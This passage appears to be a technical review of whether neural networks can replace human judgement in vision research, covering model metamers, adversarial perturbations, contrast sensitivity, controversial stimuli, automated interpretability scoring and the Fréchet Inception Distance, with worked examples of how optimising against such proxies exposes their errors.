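The network's weights stayed fixed. After 24,000 steps, its responses to the two images at the chosen layer were nearly the same. Each layer works only from the output of earlier ones, so every later layer matched too, and the network gave both images the same label. The layers before the chosen one did not have to match, so the two images could look very different. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the network's responses to it and to the photograph matched more closely than its responses to any of a million random pairs of images.

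People then saw either a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose the object's category from 16 options. There were 400 photographs, and no one saw more than one version of each. Feather and colleagues asked for the object's category rather than whether a metamer looked identical to its photograph, because people can tell two pictures apart by details that don't matter for recognising the object.

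The experiments covered five standard networks trained on ImageNet and five trained on larger datasets. Metamers from early layers mostly looked like the original photograph, and people could name them. People recognized fewer metamers from deeper layers, and by the last layers their accuracy was close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. Many metamers from the last layers looked like noise, yet the networks still classified them as accurately as the photographs.

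Feather and colleagues also tested whether changes to a network's training or design would help.

| Change to the network | Effect on how well people recognised its metamers |
|---|---|
| Self-supervised training | Some gains at middle layers, but near guessing at the last ones |
| Training on stylised pictures | No detectable effect |
| Smoothing the responses before each reduction in resolution | Large gains at middle layers, little at the last ones |
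| Adversarial training | Clear gains at late layers, but still below photographs |
| Training with random changes of the same size | No comparable gain |

Stylised training raises a network's shape bias, so its failure here means that reliance on texture does not explain the problem. Brain-Score results and accuracy on distorted pictures, two other familiar ways of ranking networks, would not have identified the better ones either, because neither correlated significantly with metamer recognition. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, metamer recognition was not significantly related even to how well each network resisted adversarial changes.

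These results make the choice of layer important when a network stands in for human perception. Many similarity measures use only the final embedding, which would be almost the same for a photograph and its noise-like metamer. LPIPS also compares early layers, so it should be less prone to this error, although Feather and colleagues did not test perceptual metrics.

The benefit of adversarial training may also depend on how researchers look for false matches. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) searched for images that kept the response of one category unit in ResNet-50 steady while changing an earlier stage, such as the pixels, as much as possible. Twenty-five people then named the images from 12 options. When the search targeted the pixels, people recognised more of the images from an adversarially trained network than from a standard one. This advantage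 shrank when the search targeted deeper layers. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Tausani and colleagues used an image generator that favours natural-looking pictures. Their images also matched less exactly, with the unit's response falling by 34% on average in the pixel version.

### Whether other networks make the same false matches

Feather and colleagues tested whether networks could recognise each other's metamers. Other networks generally failed to recognise those from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of different networks, the share of a layer's metamers that other networks recognised strongly predicted the share that people recognised. Many false matches are therefore specific to a single network.

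Combining several networks may therefore help with images built to exploit one of them. It may help little on ordinary pictures, where the classifiers that Rajalingham and colleagues tested mostly differed from people in the same ways.

In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) built metamers for three or four networks at once. Their method adjusts the image for ten steps to match one network's responses, then switches to the next network, and cycles through them for 40,000 steps. Networks not used to make the metamers recognised an average of 42% of those from late layers, compared with usually under 20% in earlier experiments. Groups of convolutional networks did best. Standard transformers produced unnatural-looking metamers that other networks rarely recognised. Metamers from adversarially trained transformers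 looked natural but still had low recognition rates.

The recognition scores come from about 25 other networks rather than from people. The correlation that Feather and colleagues found makes this a reasonable substitute for human testing, but they established it for metamers of single networks. An image that is a metamer for four networks at once could score well because of a flaw that the scoring networks share, and only tests with human viewers would reveal this.

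### Small changes that alter a network's answer

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, designed to alter a network's output. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method. A program calculates how each pixel affects the probability of a chosen wrong label, then changes the pixels to raise that probability. A limit, $\epsilon$, keeps every colour value within a few steps of the original on a scale from 0 to 255.

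Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values. If a slight change to each value raises a label's score by 0.0001, changing them all raises it by almost 20. Random noise of the same size has much less effect, because most of its changes cancel out.

Perceptual metrics built on networks have the same weakness because they calculate distances from the same internal responses. Feather and colleagues describe attacks that slightly change one picture so that its responses at an internal layer match those of a picture from another class. If someone altered a photograph of a dog to match a photograph of a cat, a metric that uses that layer would score the altered dog as nearly identical to the cat (a false match) and far from the original dog (a false alarm). Comparing several layers makes the attack harder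 but does not rule it out, since a program can just as easily calculate how each pixel affects the combined distance.

### How much the same changes sway people

Adversarial perturbations can also mislead people. Veerabadran and colleagues first flashed pictures briefly to 38 people and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Perturbations towards the wrong class raised the error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the same perturbations turned upside down. This was a medium-sized effect (Cohen's $d$, the difference divided by the spread of the data, was 0.66). However, the perturbations were fairly strong, at $\epsilon = 32$, and may have hidden useful parts of the pictures.

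Three further experiments used weaker perturbations, between 2 and 16, and gave people unlimited time. In the most convincing one, 389 people compared two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They were asked to pick the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. They chose the version the networks predicted about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture could not explain this, because both questions used the same pair. In the other two experiments, the bias was between 3 and 7 points.

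The effect was statistically reliable even at $\epsilon = 2$, but small ($d \approx 0.2$). In the omelette-style experiment, people followed these weakest perturbations on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that wasn't used to create the perturbations followed them on 85.3%.

When asked which of two perturbed pictures looked more like the target class, people also tended to choose the one made with a transformer over the one made with a convolutional network ($d = 0.91$). The transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the picture more closely.

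The results of Veerabadran and colleagues are good evidence that people and networks share some sensitivity to subtle image statistics. They are more robust than the agreement that Zhou and Firestone found on more obviously artificial images, which dropped to near chance under tighter controls in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*. But they give little reason to trust networks as proxies for people, because a metric has to get the size of a difference right as well as its direction. If a change moves people two points from chance and a network 35 points, a metric based on that network will greatly overstate the difference people see.

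### Faint patterns and busy backgrounds

Besides adversarial perturbations, which are unusual, proxies have to handle everyday changes that are barely visible. Vision scientists study these with simple striped patterns. Contrast is the difference between the light and dark stripes relative to the average brightness, and contrast sensitivity is one divided by the lowest contrast a viewer can detect. People are most sensitive to stripes of medium width, about two to four light-dark pairs per degree of the visual field. Contrast masking occurs when one pattern makes a similar one harder to see. For example, compression noise is harder to notice in grass than in a clear sky.

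Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human*, compared networks with human data on nine such tests. They put two images through a network, one with the pattern and one without, and measured the angle between the two sets of responses $F_1$ and $F_2$:

$$S = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\bigl(\cos(F_1, F_2)\bigr).$$

For each pattern, they varied the contrast from half to twice the level that people can just detect. If a network had human thresholds, $S$ would rise in the same way for every pattern when contrast is expressed as a multiple of the human threshold for that pattern. The score is the rank correlation between $S$ and this multiple, so a perfect match would be close to 1.

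The table includes two comparisons: the same measure without any network, and ColorVideoVDP, a metric designed around known properties of human vision.

| Method | Detecting stripes of different widths | Detecting stripes at different brightnesses | Masking by stripes | Masking by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14, "register" version | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
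| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-2B | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, trained by OpenAI | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| SAM ViT-H, trained to outline objects | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

No network followed the human contrast-sensitivity curve. On grey stripes of different widths, only nine of the 43 networks scored higher than the measure that used no network. Cai and colleagues had to assume a viewing distance, which determines how wide the stripes appear to a person, and this assumption could explain part of the mismatch. But a different distance would shift a network's whole curve sideways and could not smooth out the irregular responses of networks such as OpenCLIP.

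Some networks did much better on masking, where the best versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP beat ColorVideoVDP. Cai and colleagues suggest that photographs contain plenty of overlapping patterns but few barely visible ones on plain backgrounds, so networks have more chances to learn about masking. An engineer might therefore trust one of these networks more to judge noise in foliage than faint bands in a smooth sky. The choice of version matters a great deal, though. The two ViT-B/32 networks in the table share a basic design but score 0.88 and 0.40 for masking by stripes.

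In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) also found a weaker match for simple features, using a method that searches directly for human metamers. Their program alters a photograph along directions taken from a network's features. A person then tries to tell the altered version from the original, and each answer determines the size of the next change. People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early layers than to those based on its late layers. To compare layers, the researchers set one unit of change to the typical variation among 1,000 photographs, and another scale could give a different result.

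### Images on which two models disagree

When two models predict people's responses to ordinary pictures well, more pictures of the same kind may not show which model is better. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) instead created images on which two models disagree and asked people what they saw. If model A classifies an image as a 7 and model B classifies it as a 3, at least one must be wrong.

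To create such an image, a program starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score

$$c = \min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1 - p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1 - p_B(7)\,\},$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability that the image contains a 7 according to model A. If A gives 0.90 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, while B gives 0.80 for a 3 and 0.10 for a 7, the four values are 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, so $c = 0.80$. Taking the smallest value means the score is high only if both models are confident and contradict each other.

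In the first experiment, 30 people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. Golan and colleagues compared these ratings with the outputs of nine models. Images designed to make two ordinary classifiers disagree usually looked meaningless to people, which counted against both classifiers. When one of the two models was generative, meaning that it learns what images of each digit look like, people usually saw the digit that the generative model had chosen.

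A second experiment compared seven models trained on small photographs of objects with 60 people, split into two groups. A network trained both to classify images and to estimate how probable each image is predicted people's responses best overall. In both experiments, every model fell significantly short of the noise ceiling.

The rankings changed when Golan and colleagues looked only at ordinary images. For digits, classifiers predicted people's ratings better than the generative model that ranked first overall. For objects, the best predictor was a VGG-16 first trained on ImageNet, which ranked fourth overall. Someone using only ordinary images to choose a proxy would have picked a different model in both experiments. Both tasks were simple, with only ten categories each, and Golan and colleagues note that making images for every pair of models and categories becomes impractical for larger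 problems.

The idea also works for quality scores. In an older method called maximum differentiation competition, a program changes a picture to raise or lower one metric's score while holding another's fixed. If people see a change in quality, the metric whose score stayed fixed has failed to measure it.

### Why optimisation exposes these failures

A proxy's score for an image $x$ is the human judgement plus an error:

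$$s(x) = h(x) + e(x).$$

A test on ordinary images, such as the patches used to validate LPIPS, measures how large the error $e$ usually is. Optimising against the proxy searches for the highest score $s$, which favours images with a large positive $e$. For example, a good picture with a human score of 0.85 and an error of 0.05 would score 0.90. A bad picture with a human score of 0.20 and an error of 0.75 would score 0.95, so the search would select the bad picture.

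Even if such bad pictures are extremely rare, the proxy may be no safer. If one image in a million has an error that large, a random test set of 5,000 images has only about a 0.5% chance of including one. But an optimiser can calculate which pixel changes raise the score and keep making them for thousands of steps, as the programs that build metamers and adversarial perturbations do.

The risk depends on how freely the search can change the image. When Feather and colleagues added a penalty that kept metamers smooth, people recognised more of them, though still fewer than they recognised from an adversarially trained network. Limiting the search to realistic pictures from an image generator should reduce the risk in a similar way. Using a proxy to choose the best of ten photographs is much less risky than either, because only the proxy's errors on those ten photographs can affect the choice.

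## Whether networks can replace people in judging interpretability

Some researchers hope to build networks whose units, the single neurons or channels, people can understand. To optimise for this during training, they need an automatic score that predicts how well people would understand each unit, because testing every unit on human participants would take far too long. Such a score can mispredict how people will perform in an experiment, or it can predict their performance correctly in an experiment that doesn't measure understanding.

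### How experimenters test whether people understand a unit

Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced the standard task in 2021. Participants see nine images that excite a unit strongly and nine that excite it weakly, then pick which of two new images belongs with the strong set. If the strong images all contain feathers, for example, the answer is probably the picture of a bird. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers.

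*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* applied the task to 767 units from nine networks. Each participant did at least five practice trials, then 40 real trials mixed with five obvious ones that checked attention. Thirty people judged each unit. Of 133,310 recorded trials, 76,000 passed the quality checks.

With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. But the new images came from the extreme ends of each unit's range. When the experimenters took them from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses instead of the very top, accuracy fell sharply for both networks they tested. People who understood a unit well in the easier version did not necessarily understand it in the harder one. A high score therefore shows that people can tell what activates a unit most, but not that they can predict its response to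 an ordinary photograph.

The experiment cost at least $12,000, or about $16 per unit. Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, a small network from 2014, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

### Early attempts to leave people out

A cheap alternative to testing explanations on people is to test them on the network being explained. Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, compared the two approaches using heatmaps, which score how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. They computed the heatmaps with the plain gradient, layerwise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation. For each method, they masked photographs of happy or angry faces so that only the highest-scoring 5% to 60% of pixels remained visible. They then asked 62 people to name the emotion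 and ran the same masked pictures through the network.

People's accuracy produced a clear ranking of the methods, with guided backpropagation highest and the plain gradient lowest. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. The network's accuracy produced no consistent ranking. At some mask sizes it was highest for the plain gradient, so a developer who relied on it alone could have chosen the method that helped people least.

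This result is a reason for caution about one kind of machine measure, which was tested here in a weak form. The network classified only about 59% of the unmasked faces correctly, so its accuracy on masked ones was bound to be a noisy measure. People may also have done better with guided backpropagation simply because it left the outlines of the eyes and mouth visible, whether or not the network had used them. When the network was wrong, people repeated its mistake more often with guided backpropagation than with the other two methods. An explanation can therefore help people recognise a picture while making them trust the network too much, and a single score can't capture both effects.

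Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used a perceptual metric, LPIPS, as the judge instead. For the unit task, their program used LPIPS to compare each of the two new images with the nine strong ones, then chose the new image with the single closest match. It ignored the weak images.

Klindt and colleagues compared the program's choices with the human answers for ResNet-50. They measured agreement by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The AUC reached 0.71 in the early layers and was lower in the later ones, probably because LPIPS compares images position by position. This works for a unit that responds to a colour or texture, but less well for one that responds to dogs' heads, which can appear anywhere and look very different.

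Klindt and colleagues considered this good enough for a first proxy and limited their further work on networks to an early layer. There they used a simpler measure, the average similarity among the five images that excite a unit most. By this measure, combinations of units were easier to interpret than single units. They found the same pattern in recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and people. But the human answers that supported the proxy were only about networks trained on ImageNet, and the network in this analysis was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures. Nobody had checked whether LPIPS predicts human understanding for that network, or for neurons.

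### The Machine Interpretability Score

In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced LPIPS with DreamSim, the metric trained on people's choices between generated pictures. They call the result the Machine Interpretability Score. Let $E^+$ be the nine strong images and $E^-$ the nine weak ones, and let $s(q, E)$ be the average DreamSim similarity between a new image $q$ and the images in a set. The calculation first finds how much more a new image resembles the strong set than the weak one:

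$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-).$$

If $q^+$ is the new image that excites the unit strongly and $q^-$ the one that excites it weakly, the predicted probability of a correct answer is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-))}}.$$

The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 tasks with different images. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly confidence grows with the difference in similarity. Zimmermann and colleagues tuned it to 0.16 on a random 5% of the units with human data, so that the scores would cover about the same range as human accuracy.

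That value can't be right for the formula as printed. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so $\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)$ is at most 4. Multiplying by 0.16 gives at most 0.64, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.65, but the published scores reach 0.99. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), a workshop version of the paper, gives the same formula and constant. The program probably divided by 0.16 instead, which would put the scores in the published range.

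Suppose the strongly exciting new image has a similarity of 0.50 to the strong set and 0.30 to the weak set, while the other new image has similarities of 0.28 and 0.36. Then $\Delta(q^+) = 0.20$ and $\Delta(q^-) = -0.08$, a difference of 0.28. Dividing this by 0.16 gives 1.75, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.85. Multiplying by 0.16 instead would give a probability of 0.51, hardly different from guessing.

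### How well the score predicts people's answers

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the score with the human data from 2023. It correlated with human accuracy at 0.98 when averaged over a network's units. For single units the correlation was 0.80, close to a noise ceiling of 0.82, estimated by simulating 30 human answers per unit. They repeated the comparison with two older metrics in place of DreamSim.

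| Similarity measure | Correlation over networks | Correlation over single units |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The correlation of 0.98 is much less impressive than it looks, and the correlation over single units is better evidence. LPIPS also reaches 0.98 although it predicts single units poorly, because averaging over many units cancels much of the error in each. The figure also comes from only 14 conditions, covering nine networks, two of which were tested in several settings. Those settings probably include the harder versions of the task, in which people did much worse. All nine networks scored near 80% in the standard version, so much of the correlation may come from differences in task difficulty rather than differences between networks.

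Zimmermann and colleagues then tested the score on units that nobody had rated. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The high-scoring units averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low-scoring ones averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. When 236 people did the usual task with these units, they were most accurate on the high-scoring group and least accurate on the low-scoring one, with randomly chosen units in between. The score correlated with human accuracy at 0.85 across the new units.

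Choosing only extreme units makes a high correlation easier to reach. But it also tested the proxy mildly, because units whose scores are too high are more likely to be among the top 42 of several thousand. People still understood the selected units well. Training a network to raise its score would be a harder test.

### What the score found in 835 networks

Zimmermann and colleagues scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 networks without human participants. The scoring took less than an hour of computing per network on average. They estimate that the same study with people would have cost over a billion dollars.

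The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. The best units scored about equally well in every network, so most of the variation between networks came from their worst units. Some networks had a distinct group of units that scored only slightly above 0.5, and people would presumably find these units meaningless. Units in wider layers tended to score higher.

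Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower average scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The same trade-off appeared during the training of a ResNet-50, whose average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell as its accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that networks first learn simple detectors, for colours or basic shapes, and later replace them with more complex ones that are harder to understand.

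If they are right, training a network to maximise the score could favour simple detectors over useful ones, even if the score predicted people's responses perfectly. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest making the score suitable for training, but warn that networks could learn to score well while remaining hard to understand. The human evidence for the score covers only nine fully trained networks, so nobody knows whether people would find the units of a barely trained ResNet-50 as easy to interpret as a score of 0.93 implies.

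### Right answers without understanding the unit

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Julien Colin and colleagues question the human task itself, because people can succeed at it by elimination. In one example, the weak images show corn. If one of the two new images also shows corn, a participant can choose the other without knowing what excites the unit.

To measure the effect, they replaced the strong images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, and kept the weak images. People who relied only on the strong images should then have scored 50%. Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials). Both results are clearly above chance, and elimination helped more with ResNet-50.

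The Machine Interpretability Score can use elimination as well. Rearranging the difference in its formula separates two sources of success:

$$\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-) = \bigl[s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^-, E^+)\bigr] + \bigl[s(q^-, E^-) - s(q^+, E^-)\bigr].$$

The first bracket measures how much better the correct image matches the strong set, and the second how much better the wrong image matches the weak set. In the example above, the brackets are 0.22 and 0.06. If the strong images gave no information, the first bracket would be zero, and the remaining 0.06 would still give a probability of 0.59. So even if the score correlates highly with human accuracy, the score and the participants may both benefit from the same shortcut.

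Automatic scoring of explanations for text features has a similar weakness. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes structural shortcuts in the evaluation data that can inflate scores and proposes checks for removing or separating them.

How much elimination affects comparisons between networks depends on how it is corrected for. In the 2023 data, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but the order reverses when Colin and colleagues subtract the results of the control experiment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, similarly defines an explanation's usefulness as people's accuracy at predicting a model when they have the explanation, minus their accuracy without it.

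Subtraction leaves less room for improvement where the baseline is high. Suppose instead that people understand a share $u$ of the trials and answer those correctly, and succeed at the baseline rate $b$ on the rest. Their overall accuracy is then $a = u + (1 - u)b$, so

$$u = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}.$$

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the original task | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative strong images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
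| Difference | 23 points | 26 points |
| Difference divided by the remaining headroom | 0.58 | 0.57 |

By this measure the networks are practically tied. Each baseline is also uncertain by about two percentage points, so the networks' order after subtraction could be wrong. The control experiment shows that raw accuracy is a poor basis for ranking these two networks, but not that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

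It is also debatable whether elimination should count as cheating. Zimmermann and colleagues describe it as one of two legitimate strategies for the task, and people who know what a unit responds to least do know something about the unit. In the control experiment, people still saw the weak images, so only half of the explanation was missing. A study of whether people can say what a unit detects should remove the effect of elimination, but 50% may be the right baseline for a study that only asks whether the examples help people predict the unit's response.

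### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues avoided elimination by not showing weak images or offering a choice between two pictures. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so they also had people judge features from a sparse autoencoder instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder, which they trained on each network's last layer, is a small extra network that rewrites the layer's responses as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing. Zimmermann and colleagues had tried sparse autoencoders with their own score. They found no clear benefit in a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.91, but in a less interpretable layer of ResNet-50 the score rose from 0.85 to as much as 0.92.

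Participants saw nine photographs that excite a feature, heatmaps showing where the feature responded in each one, and a synthetic image designed to excite it. Some then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

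The click score depends on how strongly the feature responds at the chosen spot. If a share $p$ of the picture responds no more strongly than that spot, and a share $m$ responds no more strongly than the picture's average, the score is

$$\begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{m} & \text{if } p < m, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - m}{1 - m} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $m = 0.7$, a click at $p = 0.85$ scores 0.75. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance for every feature, but clicks at random positions would average $0.75 - 0.5m$, which is 0.5 only when $m = 0.5$ and falls to 0.40 when $m = 0.7$. Features that respond in a few small spots usually have a high $m$, so this scale puts them at a slight disadvantage.

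The table shows results for six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from category labels, and all the networks except ViT-S are about the same size. Plausibility measures how well people's descriptions fit the images that activate a feature, and agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions are.

| Network | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
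| ViT-S | 80.3% | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0% | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0% | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6% | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4% | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than the four networks of the same size that were trained with newer methods, and the networks rank similarly on all three measures. People felt most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what they were. Asking people how well they understand a feature would therefore be a poor substitute for testing their understanding.

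The study still relies on a proxy, however. CLIP ViT-B/16 calculates the plausibility scores by comparing each description with image crops, and it is also one of the six networks under test. Colin and colleagues recalculated the scores with six other image-text networks. Among the five tested networks of equal size, ViT-B always came first and SigLIP last, so the main result doesn't depend on which network calculates the scores. CLIP's own rank did change, from second of the five when CLIP calculated the scores to fourth when BLIP, another image-text network, did.

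### What predicts whether people understand a network's features

Colin and colleagues also looked for network properties that correlate with understandable features, and one was agreement with people's similarity judgements. Networks that agreed more with people on the THINGS odd-one-out choices, which mostly concern broad differences between kinds of object, also had more understandable features. The correlations were 0.84 for the click score and 0.85 for both description measures. For the coarse triplets in Levels, the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.71 and were not statistically significant.

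Fine-grained agreement showed no such relation. For NIGHTS, the dataset behind DreamSim, all three correlations were negative, between −0.33 and −0.47, and for the fine triplets in Levels they were close to zero. Colin and colleagues conclude that people understand a network's features better when its broad categories resemble their own, and that matching people's sense of visual detail doesn't help.

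With only six networks, this is more a hypothesis than a finding. A correlation across so few must be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of fine-grained agreement. Colin and colleagues also calculated about 30 correlations on the same six networks, and the THINGS results, with p-values of about 0.03, would not be significant after a strict correction for that many tests. Understanding was more strongly related to locality, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99. Networks whose features respond in small, well-defined areas had more understandable features. The researchers note that locality and coarse agreement may rise together, in which case six networks are too few to tell which one matters.

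These results concern how well people understand a network's own features, so they don't show that DreamSim is the wrong metric for the Machine Interpretability Score, which uses it to measure how alike images look. A network can help assess other networks' units well even if its own features are hard to understand. The evidence on DreamSim in this role is its correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy on single units, and elimination may account for part of that correlation.

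The two studies found similar correlations between ImageNet accuracy and interpretability but drew different conclusions. Zimmermann and colleagues found that more accurate networks are harder to understand, with correlations of −0.5 to −0.6 across 835 networks. Colin and colleagues report that performance and interpretability are unrelated, although their correlations with accuracy were −0.48 for the click score, −0.60 for plausibility and −0.48 for agreement. They tested six networks, which is too few to distinguish correlations of that size from zero, so their result is compatible with either the decline that Zimmermann and colleagues found or no decline.

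The larger study covers 835 networks but has no human answers for most of them. The 2023 experiment tested people and found that interpretability did not depend on accuracy when the examples were photographs, though it seemed to fall as accuracy rose when they were synthetic images. The decline in the larger study could therefore be real, or it could come from using DreamSim as a proxy for people. If the units of more accurate networks respond to things that look different but that people recognise as related, such as several kinds of musical instrument, DreamSim might underrate those units' interpretability. Running the human task on units from the most and least accurate networks would show which explanation is right, and a small sample of such answers could also be used to correct the DreamSim score.

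## Whether networks can replace people in rating images

Developers of image generators want to know after every change whether the pictures have improved. Most use a score calculated with a pretrained network instead of asking people each time. The most common score rates tens of thousands of pictures together. More recently, some developers have asked a vision-language model about single pictures or pairs, much as a researcher would ask a person.

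### The Fréchet Inception Distance

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones. A program runs both sets, usually 50,000 pictures each, through the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3. It takes each picture's embedding, here 2,048 numbers, from the layer just before the labels. The program then fits a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to each set of embeddings. This requires only the set's mean $\mu$ and its covariance $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated,

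$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower scores are better.

If each embedding were a single number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula would reduce to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$. Suppose the number measures how furry a picture looks, and real photographs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 scores $1 + 1 = 2$. A generator that gives half its pictures a value of 3 and the other half 7 also has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so it scores a perfect 0 even though it never produces the middling values that are most common in real photographs.

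### How ImageNet categories affect the score

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) added one generated portrait to a set of 49,999 others and traced which regions of it most affected FID. These regions were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no category for people, so Inception responds to things that do have ImageNet categories, such as seat belts and bow ties.

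A generator might therefore improve its FID just by producing such objects as often as they occur in real photographs. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this by selecting generated pictures, without altering them, so that Inception's top labels were as frequent as in the real set. FID fell by about 10%. They then generated 250,000 pictures and used a program to choose how often to sample each one to minimize the FID of the resulting 50,000. As a check, they computed the same distance with CLIP's embeddings.

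| Pictures | FID, random selection | FID, optimised selection | Change in FID | Change in CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −5% |

The selected pictures looked no better, even though FID fell by 60%, which researchers would normally consider a breakthrough. Pictures with the largest and smallest sampling weights had visible faults about equally often. This conclusion comes from inspecting samples, not from a formal experiment with viewers, although the small changes in CLIP distance support it.

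The same problem can arise by accident. Projected FastGAN, a generator trained using an ImageNet network, reached about the same FID on faces as an older generator, StyleGAN2, but distorted the faces more. StyleGAN2 correctly scored better on the distance based on CLIP.

### A comparison with 207,000 human responses

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison of FID with human judgments. It tested 41 generators trained on four image collections (ImageNet, bedrooms, faces, and the very small pictures of CIFAR-10). More than 1,000 paid participants saw one picture at a time and judged whether it was real or generated. The study scored a generator as more realistic when people made more mistakes.

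Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which generate images by removing noise, were the most realistic on every collection except faces. There they tied with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones. FID often ranked the GANs higher. Outside CIFAR-10, none of the common metrics computed from Inception's embeddings correlated strongly with human judgements.

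Stein and colleagues found that variety, which FID also rewards, did not explain the discrepancy. The diffusion models might have deserved their lower ranking if their pictures were too alike, but GigaGAN, for example, matched the variety of the training photographs less closely than most of them did and still had a better FID.

Replacing the Inception embedding network with the self-supervised DINOv2 largely solved the problem, as the same Fréchet formula then agreed much better with people. A large version of CLIP also did well, but a smaller version and a newer classifier trained on more categories did not. DreamSim, which was trained on human similarity judgements, did well except on ImageNet. Training on such judgements evidently isn't necessary for judging realism, and it doesn't guarantee a better result.

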